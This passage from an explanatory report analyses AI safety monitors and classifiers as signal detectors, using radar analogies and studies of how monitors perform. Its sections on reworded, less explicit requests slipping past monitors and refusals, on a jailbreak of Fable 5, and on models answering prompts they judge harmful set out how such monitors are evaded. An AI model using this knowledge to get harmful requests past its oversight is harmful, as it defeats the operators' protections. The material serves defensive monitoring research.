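and for rarer items, with β between 3/4 and 1, it is r = (1 − √(1 − β))². Above the boundary, the best test's two error probabilities both go to zero as n grows. Below it, no test does better than guessing in the limit. Yuri Ingster proved this first and Jin later proved it independently, as Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, recount. Donoho and Jin's own contribution was to show that higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary without being told β or r.

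Identifying the shifted items is harder. Haupt and colleagues show that thresholding each score can make both the share of false flags and the share of missed items go to zero only if r > β. Finding every shifted item without error is harder still. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives the boundary for this as r = (1 + √(1 − β))².

For 63 shifted items in a million, β is 0.7, and the three boundaries are:

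| Goal | Required r | Required shift |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that shifted items are present | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Identify nearly all of them, with few false flags | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Identify all of them without error | 2.4 | 8.1 |

These limits hold as n grows without bound, and a million scores is too few to reach them. Suppose a simple test raises an alarm if three or more scores in a million exceed 4.8. Noise alone sets it off about 5% of the time. With 63 items shifted by 2.4, it goes off only about 15% of the time, while a shift of 3.5 sets it off 97% of the time. Higher criticism may do somewhat better than this count, but Donoho and Jin warn that the sample size needed close to the boundary can be enormous. The figure for identification is also optimistic, since at a shift of 4.4, a threshold of 4 would catch about 41 of the 63 items along with 32 false flags.

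There is still a gap between the goals at this sample size. An operator could use evidence that a new kind of misuse is present to justify an investigation or a better classifier, even if that evidence couldn't justify action against any particular user.

However, detecting whether harmful requests are present depends heavily on knowing the noise. In the simulation, 43 high scores were convincing only because the bell curve predicts 22. If ordinary changes in what people ask could double the number of high-scoring benign conversations from one day to the next, 43 high scores would not be evidence of harmful requests. Axelsson pointed out in 1999 that applying detection theory to intrusions requires a statistical model of normal traffic.

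## Does benign traffic have a noise floor?

Benign traffic does have a noise floor in one sense. Some people with harmful aims send the same text as people with innocent aims, and no classifier that reads only the text can tell them apart. This floor depends on what other information the monitor has about the sender and on which requests the operator counts as harmful, rather than on a constant like kT.

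### Irreducible overlap and classifier shortfall

A receiver's noise floor combines thermal noise with noise from the amplifier. The overlap between a monitor's scores for benign and harmful requests also has two parts. Irreducible overlap would remain even with the best possible classifier, because benign and harmful senders produce the same evidence. Classifier shortfall is the extra overlap from the classifier's own errors, which better training could reduce.

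Identical requests are the clearest case of irreducible overlap. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for help finding a flaw in a program, and 999 want to fix the program while one wants to break into it. A rule that uses only the text can't tell the requests apart. If it flags them all, 0.1% of the flags are correct, and if it flags none, it misses the attacker. Flagging a random half would catch the attacker half the time, and on average 0.1% of the flags would still be correct.

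Such a request can still be strong evidence of harm. Suppose the invented service from the previous section has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and 40 of those 100 consist of requests like this one. About 39,960 benign conversations then look exactly the same. The request is a hundred times as common among harmful conversations as among benign ones, and seeing it raises the chance that a conversation is harmful from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. But catching all 40 means also flagging the identical benign conversations, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.4%. At a rate of 0.04%, recall can't exceed 64%, even if the classifier recognises the other 60 harmful conversations perfectly. The Gaussian model has no such limit, because a developer can always get more recall by increasing d′.

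People rarely send the same text word for word, but differences in wording may carry little information about intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise and the other slightly more like a plan. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to refuse malicious requests, answered the first in full and refused the second, although someone with harmful aims could send either.

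*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on matched benign, malicious and dual-use versions of the same task. Dual-use requests have both legitimate and harmful applications, and models' behaviour on them often changed when the wording changed slightly. If a classifier's score also changes when the new wording carries no information about intent, that change is shortfall, much like the noise an amplifier adds.

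Yuan and colleagues responded by judging the answer instead of the sender. They trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, this improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones. The approach avoids part of the overlap because the detail in a reply can be observed, unlike the sender's intent. But benign senders also get the less detailed answer.

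### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 deal with the overlap by accepting false positives. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
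| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk category are distinguished by context, namely who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier that reads only the request can't verify either, so Anthropic planned to block the whole category until it had better ways to limit access to trusted users.

The classifiers also block requests that fall within the safety margin, though these are probably benign. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request therefore has to look very clearly safe to get through.

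This policy can make sense even at very low precision. By the expected-loss rule, blocking a request with a 0.1% chance of being harmful is worthwhile if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false flag. An operator could reasonably judge that helping with a serious cyberattack is that bad. Anthropic also makes each false flag less harmful by sending the blocked request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets an answer. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

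The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets only slightly past the classifiers may unlock nothing worse than material inside the margin. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, and classed the behaviour as borderline. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

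A more capable model can justify a wider margin even if its traffic stays the same, because a missed harmful request does more damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's September successor, attributes a wider margin to increased cyber capability.

### How much of the overlap can training remove?

Anthropic's biology classifier shows how large the shortfall can be. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to carve out benign uses in detail, and retrained it on new data based on those rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in testing this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. The change mainly helps people asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology. Most of the blocking therefore didn't come from irreducible overlap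 between benign and harmful requests.

But some of the 85% reduction could come from a looser threshold instead of better separation of harmful from benign requests, so the figure isn't a clean measurement of shortfall. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish recall before and after the change.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model. In these fields, benign and harmful work use some of the same science. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

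Results like this can only put an upper limit on the irreducible part. To measure it, developers would need many matching requests from people whose intentions they knew.

### Why the floor has no constant

Irreducible overlap depends on the evidence the monitor has. More evidence often raises the best achievable recall at a given false-positive rate a lot, and it can't lower it, since the monitor could ignore the extra evidence.

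A sender's identity is one kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two versions of the same model: Fable 5.1 for everyone, and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted people and organisations. Suppose 90% of the 39,960 benign senders in the example got vetted access and none of the 40 harmful ones did. The monitor for general users would then cover 3,996 benign conversations and the 40 harmful ones. Precision on the shared text would rise from 0.1% to 1%, with no change to the text or the classifier. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that the company has expanded the vetting programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

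A claim of authorization in the prompt is much weaker evidence, because anyone can type one. Models sometimes give such claims too much weight. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

A sender's history is also evidence, but only if the operator keeps it. Anthropic retains Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, and the stated purposes include catching abuse spread over several requests and reducing false positives, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Many business customers want no retention, so Anthropic is introducing a system that lets them store the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. The noise floor can therefore depend on a customer's data-retention terms. Later actions, such as running an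 exploit against someone else's server, may establish intent, but they come too late to block the original request.

The floor also moves when the operator changes its definition of harm. Fable 5.1 can search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards often blocked. It still can't search compiled programs, because attackers use that technique more than defenders do, although some people have innocent reasons for it, according to the system card. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that interventions by the cyber safeguards were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect about 60% fewer of these interventions per session, but that figure reflects both better classification and a new definition of what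 to block, so it doesn't measure how much the shortfall has shrunk.

Unlike Boltzmann's constant, part of Anthropic's definition depends on which models other companies have released. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If a competitor releases a stronger model, some requests to find those vulnerabilities become acceptable.

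### Clutter and impulsive interference

Thermal noise is the easiest noise for radio engineers to deal with. Lightning, car ignitions and electrical switches cause impulsive interference, which comes in short, strong bursts separated by quieter periods. Its average power may be modest, but its peaks are much higher than those of Gaussian noise with the same average power. Receivers often clip the largest peaks, because a very large sample is more likely to come from a burst than from the signal.

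Radar operators also contend with clutter, the unwanted echoes from the sea, the ground or rain. Raising the transmitter's power doesn't solve the problem, because it strengthens the clutter along with the target's echo. Benign AI traffic is more like clutter than thermal noise. A vaccine researcher's question about a pathogen, for example, is a real request about the same subject as a harmful one, rather than a random disturbance.

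Engineers often find a target in clutter by measuring another of its properties. Unlike the ground, a moving aircraft shifts the frequency of its echo, so a radar that sorts echoes by frequency can improve detection by around a million to one. Vetting users works on the same principle, because it adds evidence that differs between benign and malicious users.

The instrument can also change the noise distribution, as happened with radar clutter. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (Weinberg, 2017) recounts that the low-resolution radars of the 1960s received approximately Gaussian sea clutter, with exponentially distributed power, because each measurement added up echoes from a large patch of sea. Later radars had finer resolution, and their clutter had much longer tails because a single wave could dominate a small patch. Detectors designed for the old clutter no longer held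 their intended false-alarm rate or became much less sensitive. By analogy, a new classifier could change the distribution of benign scores even if users kept asking the same things.

### What heavy tails do to the threshold

Near a Gaussian threshold of 4.3, a tenfold cut in false positives costs only about half a standard deviation, as the previous section showed. If the share of benign scores above t instead falls as 1/t³, the same cut multiplies the threshold by the cube root of 10, about 2.15. The table compares Gaussian, exponential and cubic tails that all give ten false positives per million at the same threshold:

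| False positives per million | Gaussian tail | Exponential tail | Cubic tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 19.8 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 42.6 |

For 50% recall, the median harmful score must reach the threshold. Each successive row of the table therefore requires less than 1 dB of extra signal with the Gaussian tail but 6.7 dB with the cubic one, so rarer misuse would be much harder to detect if the tail were cubic.

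Very high scores would also be weaker evidence of harm. If harmful scores had the same cubic distribution as benign ones but shifted up by 4, a score of 10 would be about eight times as common among harmful items as among benign ones, but a score of 100 would be only 1.2 times as common. For the same reason, clipping large peaks in impulsive noise loses little information.

However, a classifier's score has no units, unlike a radio signal's voltage, which has a physical scale because it adds to the noise voltage. Replacing every positive score with its logarithm preserves the ranking, so recall at each false-positive rate stays the same. For radar, *Multipulse Order Statistic Constant False Alarm Rate Detector in Pareto Background* (2019) uses the corresponding fact that the logarithm of a power-law variable has an exponential tail. On a log scale, multiplying the threshold by 2.15 becomes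 adding 0.77.

The difficulty of detection therefore depends on both the shape of the benign tail and where the harmful scores fall on the same scale.

Benign scores can have a heavy tail even when the scores within each group of traffic are Gaussian. Suppose 99% of benign scores have a mean of 0, and the other 1%, from people doing security work, have a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If all the traffic were like the first group, a threshold of 4.26 would give 10 false positives per million. But that threshold also flags about 10% of the security work, so the overall rate is about 1,000 per million, and nearly all of those false positives come from security work.

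### Constant-false-alarm-rate detection

A standard way to handle radar noise that varies from place to place is a constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector, which estimates the noise near each point it tests and sets the threshold accordingly. The radar divides the distance it covers into cells. To test a cell, the detector adds up the power in N neighbouring cells, skipping those immediately beside it because they may contain some of the target's echo, and multiplies the total by a factor τ. It reports a target if the power in the tested cell exceeds the result.

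For noise power with an exponential distribution, Weinberg gives the false-alarm probability as

P_FA = (1 + τ)^(−N)

The average noise power does not appear in the formula. To see why, call the average m. If the neighbouring cells add up to S, noise alone exceeds τS with probability exp(−τS/m). S is a sum of N independent terms, so the average of this exponential is a product of N identical factors. Each factor works out at 1/(1 + τ), because both the neighbours and the tested cell scale with m, which cancels. An engineer can therefore choose τ from the tolerated false-alarm rate alone:

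τ = P_FA^(−1/N) − 1

*Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) uses the neighbours' average instead of their sum in the same rule, so its multiplier is N times larger.

With 32 neighbours and a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000, the threshold is 10.7 times the measured average. A detector that knew the true average could use 9.2 times. The higher threshold means the detector needs extra SNR to keep the same detection probability, which *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) calls CFAR loss. For 50% detection of a target whose echo fluctuates, Weinberg's formulas give a loss of about 0.6 dB with 32 neighbours and 2.7 dB with eight.

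The method works when the neighbours resemble the tested cell, but they don't at the edge of a patch of stronger clutter. If the clutter on one side is 10 dB stronger and half the neighbours lie on each side, a tested cell just inside the strong clutter has a false-alarm rate about sixty times the intended one. Just outside it, the threshold is so high that the method misses weak targets. A strong second target among the neighbours can also raise the threshold enough to hide the first.

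Weinberg found that a version using one of the highest neighbouring values instead of the sum lost less sensitivity when there was a strong second target, but performed slightly worse when there wasn't one. For power-law clutter, the detector needs a different rule, which in effect compares logarithms.

### Separate thresholds for separate domains

A monitor could similarly use one threshold for security work, another for medicine and so on. In an invented example, the service has 9.9 million ordinary conversations and 100,000 about security, with mean benign scores of 0 and 3 as before. Of the 100 harmful conversations, 80 are in security. In each domain, harmful scores average 4 standard deviations above the benign ones. The operator can afford 1,000 false flags a day:

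| How the operator sets thresholds | Caught in ordinary traffic (of 20) | Caught in security (of 80) | Benign security work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold everywhere | 2 | 76 | 1% |
| Same false-positive rate in each domain | 12 | 49 | 0.01% |
| Most harmful conversations caught overall | 10 | 75 | 0.65% |

Using the same false-positive rate in every domain, as CFAR would, cuts false flags on security professionals by a factor of 100. But the monitor then catches 61 harmful conversations instead of 78, because it allows fewer false flags in the domain where most of the harm is. The operator catches the most, 85, by flagging the conversations with the highest probability of harm given both their score and their domain. This requires an estimate of each domain's base rate of harm, which a CFAR detector doesn't use.

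Estimating the local noise is also harder for a monitor. If an operator flagged the top 0.01% of unlabelled security traffic, practically all of the ten conversations flagged each day would be harmful. The harmful conversations would raise the threshold, so the monitor would catch 10 of the 80 instead of 49. A radar detector reduces this problem by measuring the average noise and calculating the tail from a known distribution. A monitor that assumed a bell curve could get the tail badly wrong. The alternative is to count false positives in traffic that somebody has checked. At a rate of one in 10,000, observing 100 false positives takes a million benign conversations, which is ten days of security traffic in this example, and the traffic may change during that time.

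A conversation can begin as ordinary coding and turn into security work, so the monitor may assign it to the wrong domain. If the domains have equal false-positive rates, a benign security conversation that the monitor treats as ordinary has a 24% chance of being flagged. A harmful ordinary conversation that it treats as security work has only about a 0.3% chance of being flagged, which would give an attacker a reason to imitate security work.

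Local thresholds also cannot separate the 1,000 people who send the same text. Their requests belong to the same domain and get the same score, so any threshold flags all of them or none.

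## How far do harmful requests stand out from real benign traffic?

Harmful requests that a model refuses stand out clearly from ordinary traffic, but those it answers do so much less. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured both groups on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Depending on the wording, refused requests averaged 3.1 to 4.9 benign standard deviations above the benign mean, and answered ones averaged 1.2 to 1.5. If benign and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the harmful ones at a 1% false-positive rate requires a separation of about 3.2 standard deviations.

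### Seven monitors on the same requests

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each, which ask for the same thing but differ in how explicitly they state the aim. Karne sent each version to Gemma 4 eight times and counted it as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 requests in their most explicit version, 71 in the middle version and 340 in the least explicit one. For 344 requests, it refused the most explicit version every time but answered at least one less explicit version. For 86% of these, two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer.

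Four of the monitors are language models that classify the request's text, and two are probes on Gemma's activations. The last, Latent Guard, compares those activations with their averages over 100 harmful and 100 harmless example prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat. The table shows results for the least explicit version, except in the last column, which counts how many of the 344 requests got past the monitor in a version the model answers.

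| Monitor | Area under ROC curve | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Missed (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

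Every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. The probes had larger areas under the ROC curve than gpt-oss-safeguard, but they caught less than half as many of the answered requests.

Karne split the requests into eight categories of harm to check whether the model answers milder requests, which monitors should score lower. With the four text classifiers pooled, recall in every category was 1.1 to 1.9 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones.

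An experiment suggests that Qwen3Guard treats explicit wording itself as evidence of harm. Karne computed the average difference in the classifier's activations between the most and least explicit versions of requests, then added it while the classifier processed other requests in their least explicit version. The text didn't change, but the share of answered requests that the classifier flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a difference computed the same way from harmless prompts raised the share to 96%. The model's refusals also follow explicit wording.

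### More monitors or better training

Operators often run several monitors, hoping one will catch what another misses. Karne tested all 21 pairs, flagging a request if either monitor did. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, against 153 for the best single monitor, but it flagged 1.8% of benign prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when its threshold was loosened to give the same false-positive rate.

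When Karne limited every combination to flagging 1% of benign prompts, no pair beat the best single monitor. The best pair missed 163 harmful requests, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one pair, which missed 133.

Karne attributes the failure to shared blind spots, but these explain only part of it. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. Yet even if the best pair's misses had been independent, it would have missed 149 requests, compared with 153 for a single monitor. Most of the benefit disappears because the two monitors share one false-positive budget, so each needs a stricter threshold.

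Retraining worked much better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time so that it flagged 1% of WildChat. The table shows recall on answered requests in their least explicit version, and false-positive rates on two kinds of harmless prompt.

| Training data | Recall | False positives, inexplicit harmless prompts | False positives, harmless prompts with alarming words |
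|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in all three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless prompts with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When only harmful examples had inexplicit wording, the classifier learned to treat that wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless prompts in all three versions largely corrected this. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a more obvious remedy, eliminated the gains on benchmarks the classifier hadn't trained on.

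If the score distributions are bell curves of equal width, raising recall from 24% to 89% at the same false-positive rate is equivalent to raising d′ from about 1.6 to 3.6, or 7 dB. Most of the overlap on these requests was therefore due to the classifier's limitations and could be removed. This is better evidence than Anthropic's 85% cut in diverted biology requests, because Karne held the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic fixed and reported recall.

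The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar requests, with average recall rising only from 44% to 55% on 24 other benchmarks. The 1% rate on WildChat also doesn't show the new false positives on harmless requests that contain alarming words, which would affect programmers who talk about killing processes. When Karne repeated the training on Llama Guard 3, recall rose from 5% to 90%, but false positives on such requests rose from under 2% to 30%, or 13% with the penalty.

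### Testing the Gaussian model

Karne's separations come from a "harm reading", which measures how far Gemma's activations lie along the direction from typical harmless prompts to typical harmful ones. Latent Guard flags prompts whose harm reading exceeds a threshold, so we can check the Gaussian model against its measured recall.

The benign readings are roughly Gaussian, but not at the far end:

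| Share of benign prompts above the cut | Measured cut | Cut for a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| 1% | 2.11 | 2.33 |
| 0.5% | 2.45 | 2.58 |
| 0.1% | 3.44 | 3.09 |

Only about ten prompts lie above the last cut, 3.44, so its position is uncertain. But a normal distribution would put only about three prompts in 10,000 above 3.44, and the chance of seeing ten or more would be less than one in a thousand. The benign tail is therefore probably heavier than normal at the false-positive rates that matter most. An engineer who assumed a normal distribution and set the threshold at 3.09 to flag 0.1% of benign prompts would have flagged between 0.1% and 0.5% of them.

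For the harmful requests, take the measured 1% cut of 2.11 and assume that harmful readings spread as widely as benign ones. The answered groups have means of 1.22 to 1.54, so the formula predicts recall of 19% to 28%. Latent Guard caught 24% of the answered requests in the least explicit version and 28% in the middle one, so the model does well here. (In the most explicit version it caught 2 of 12, too few to test anything.)

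The same calculation overestimates recall for refused requests. It predicts 83%, 96% and 99.7% as the wording becomes more explicit, but Latent Guard caught 66%, 78% and 88%.

The assumption of equal widths is to blame. Karne gives confidence intervals for the group means, and their widths imply that readings within each group vary more than benign ones. For the least explicit version, the standard deviations are about 1.9 for refused requests and 1.4 for answered ones. Allowing for this gives much better predictions:

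| Requests | False-positive rate | Predicted recall, equal widths | Predicted recall, wider curves | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 10% | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| Answered | 1% | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| Answered | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 8% |
| Refused | 10% | 98% | 85% | 86% |
| Refused | 1% | 83% | 69% | 66% |
| Refused | 0.1% | 35% | 42% | 41% |

With the wider curves, every prediction is within four percentage points of the measurement. The bell curve therefore describes this monitor's scores reasonably well, but each group needs its own mean and width, and the thresholds have to come from real benign scores.

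The extra width helps at strict thresholds because some harmful requests score far above their group's average. With equal widths, Qwen3Guard's area of 0.85 would imply a recall of about 20% at a 1% false-positive rate on the least explicit versions of all 647 requests, but it flagged 40%. Six of the seven monitors beat their equal-width predictions, and WildGuard roughly matched its prediction. In contrast, the Llama 2 jailbreak detector described earlier caught far fewer attacks than expected from its area.

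But good performance at a 1% false-positive rate doesn't guarantee good performance at 0.1%. At 0.1%, Qwen3Guard and the attention probe caught none of the 340 answered requests. The invented service needed a false-positive rate of about 8 in a million. At that rate, the harm reading would catch only about 1% of the answered requests, even if the benign tail were Gaussian that far out.

### The selection effect

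A model that refuses harmful requests is already acting as a detector. If its refusals depend on evidence similar to what the monitor uses, the most obvious harmful requests are the most likely to be refused, and those that remain are harder to detect than average. The monitor's average recall across all harmful requests then overstates its recall on the ones the model didn't refuse.

On the middle version, Latent Guard flagged 72% of the 647 requests, about 469, but the model would have refused all but about 20 of those anyway. Refusal alone stopped 89% of the requests, and adding Latent Guard raised that to 92%. If Latent Guard's score had been unrelated to the model's refusals, it would have caught about 51 of the 71 requests the model answered, instead of 20.

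This is hard to see in ordinary benchmarks because models refuse most of the requests in them. Gemma 4 answered only 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording, so a monitor's overall recall almost entirely reflected its recall on refused requests.

The size of the effect depends on which model the monitor protects. Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the least explicit requests. Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests 3.4 times as often as answered ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught about the same share of each.

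A flag on a refused request can still be useful because it may help an operator identify an account that keeps trying, and a model that has refused eight times could comply on the ninth attempt. Karne's measure captures what the monitor adds to blocking, which is only one reason to run it.

Models also sometimes answer requests that they can recognise as harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked models to classify prompts as harmful or benign, and separately to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that a monitor that asks the same model to classify each prompt can catch some of the harmful requests the model answered.

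### Refusal as the benchmark to beat

A monitor might still be worthwhile if it catches more harmful requests than the model's own refusals do, for the same number of false alarms. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 open-weight models with 38 monitors that use activations. Their test set has 1,712 harmful and 536 benign prompts, reworded to be misleading about whether they are harmful. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the benign ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused.

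The result depended on which token's activations a monitor used. The published version of Latent Guard uses those at the last token of the user's request, and it caught 23% of the harmful prompts, fewer than refusal did. When Mishra and colleagues applied the same method at the last token before the reply, it caught 44%. A simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs caught 24%.

To see where the improvement came from, they separated the prompts that the model refused from those it answered. The monitor missed 6% of the refused ones, which cost it about 2 percentage points of recall relative to refusal, and it flagged 18% of the answered ones, which added about 12. (These are medians across models, so they don't add up exactly. The median gain within a model was 7 points.)

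However, much of the gain on "answered" prompts came from replies that weren't harmful. Mishra and colleagues had counted a prompt as answered if the reply contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

They also tested whether the monitors were detecting harm or predicting refusal. The models often disagree about which prompts to refuse, and when two models disagree, a score that depended only on the prompt couldn't follow both decisions. Scores taken just before the reply tended to follow each model's decisions, while scores taken at the end of the request mostly didn't. Of the 38 monitors, only those that followed the model's decisions clearly beat refusal. Such a monitor can detect that a model is close to refusing, but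 it can't catch a request that the model is entirely willing to answer.

The title's conclusion applies to monitors that use the model's own activations. Llama Guard 3, which was trained separately and sees only the text, caught 40% and clearly beat refusal in nine of the 15 models. It came last in Karne's comparison, which used different prompts and a stricter threshold, so how well it separates harmful from benign requests isn't a fixed property of the classifier the way a noise figure is of an amplifier.

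### Flags on agents that refuse

Refused requests can count as noise as well as signal. In their October benchmark of AI-agent transcripts, Pramod and colleagues paired harmful transcripts with "refusal twins", which copy a harmful transcript up to some point and then end with the agent refusing to continue. They made 1,644 twins, three for each of 548 transcripts. The agent refuses just before its first concretely harmful action in one twin, just before the act that would achieve the attacker's goal in another, and at a random point between those two in the third.

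They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of ordinary benign transcripts, then applied it to the twins in which the agent does nothing harmful. Monitors that rate the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these twins with most of the models tested. A monitor that rates the intent of the whole conversation flagged 82% to 99% with nearly all models. It typically gave the refusal a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently because a message explaining why a task looks like fraud confirms that someone wanted fraud.

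Whether these flags are errors depends on the monitor's purpose. Pramod and colleagues count them as false positives because they define harm by what the agent does. An operator looking for malicious users might want them, since the user was trying to do something harmful.

The monitors that rate actions still ranked harmful transcripts well above the twins, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.91. But a threshold chosen on ordinary tasks is too low for transcripts that come close to harm, and a stricter one isn't always available. These monitors give scores from 1 to 10, and so many benign transcripts score near the top that, when the monitor ran on Gemma 4, five of six core combinations of monitor and attack type couldn't meet a 2% budget.

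### Calibrating a monitor

A radio engineer can use a signal generator to feed a receiver a signal of known power, then lower the power until the receiver misses the signal too often. With the generator off, only noise remains, and a receiver with a 10 MHz bandwidth provides about ten million independent samples of it every second.

A monitor's testers must use sample prompts, and no unit measures how strong a harmful signal a prompt contains. Karne's three versions of each request, which vary in explicitness, are a rough substitute for turning down the signal generator in a receiver test. Two language models gave the versions average explicitness scores of 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1 out of 10. Two human annotators, who each checked 100 sets, usually agreed on which version was least explicit. But they reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33% of sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing.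 Some requests are also missing because the language model that wrote the versions declined 29 of them, mostly about biology.

Samples of benign traffic can also be unrepresentative. Karne's benign pool left out long prompts and any conversations that WildChat had labelled toxic, but a deployed monitor would have to score both. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts, instead of 1%, in a similar pool from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of the new pool raised WildGuard's misses from 177 to 258 of the 344 harmful requests, and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330.

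The choice of benign examples can change which detection method looks better. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds using only harmless prompts with alarming words, a linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. But at that threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while the models refused about 4% of them.

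*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports a more basic mistake in measuring false positives. Its detector looks for attacks that plant false information in an AI agent's memory. The original false-positive rate came from sessions in which a defence had stopped an attempted attack. On 4,160 ordinary sessions, the detector flagged 25% when consulting memory was optional and 58% when it was mandatory, because it flagged every agent that consulted its memory before sending something.

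Small samples add error even when they represent the traffic well. In one check, Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on 58 benign decomposition transcripts, aiming for a false-positive rate of 10%. On fresh transcripts, the monitors' actual rates ranged from 1.3% to 13%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* allows for this error by choosing stricter thresholds certified to keep the false-positive rate within a set limit. On unseen requests, thresholds certified for 5% flagged only 1.8% to 3.3% of benign items, but they also lost some recall.

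Some monitors also add randomness. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard cluster so closely below 1 that Karne's threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Between 17% and 25% of the model's verdicts changed from run to run, so Karne used a majority vote over three runs.

The number of benign examples also limits how low a false-positive rate testers can demonstrate. If a monitor's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of n benign prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if a test produces no false flags, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule and warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a drug causes none. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating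 safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975, and it is now part of drug regulation.

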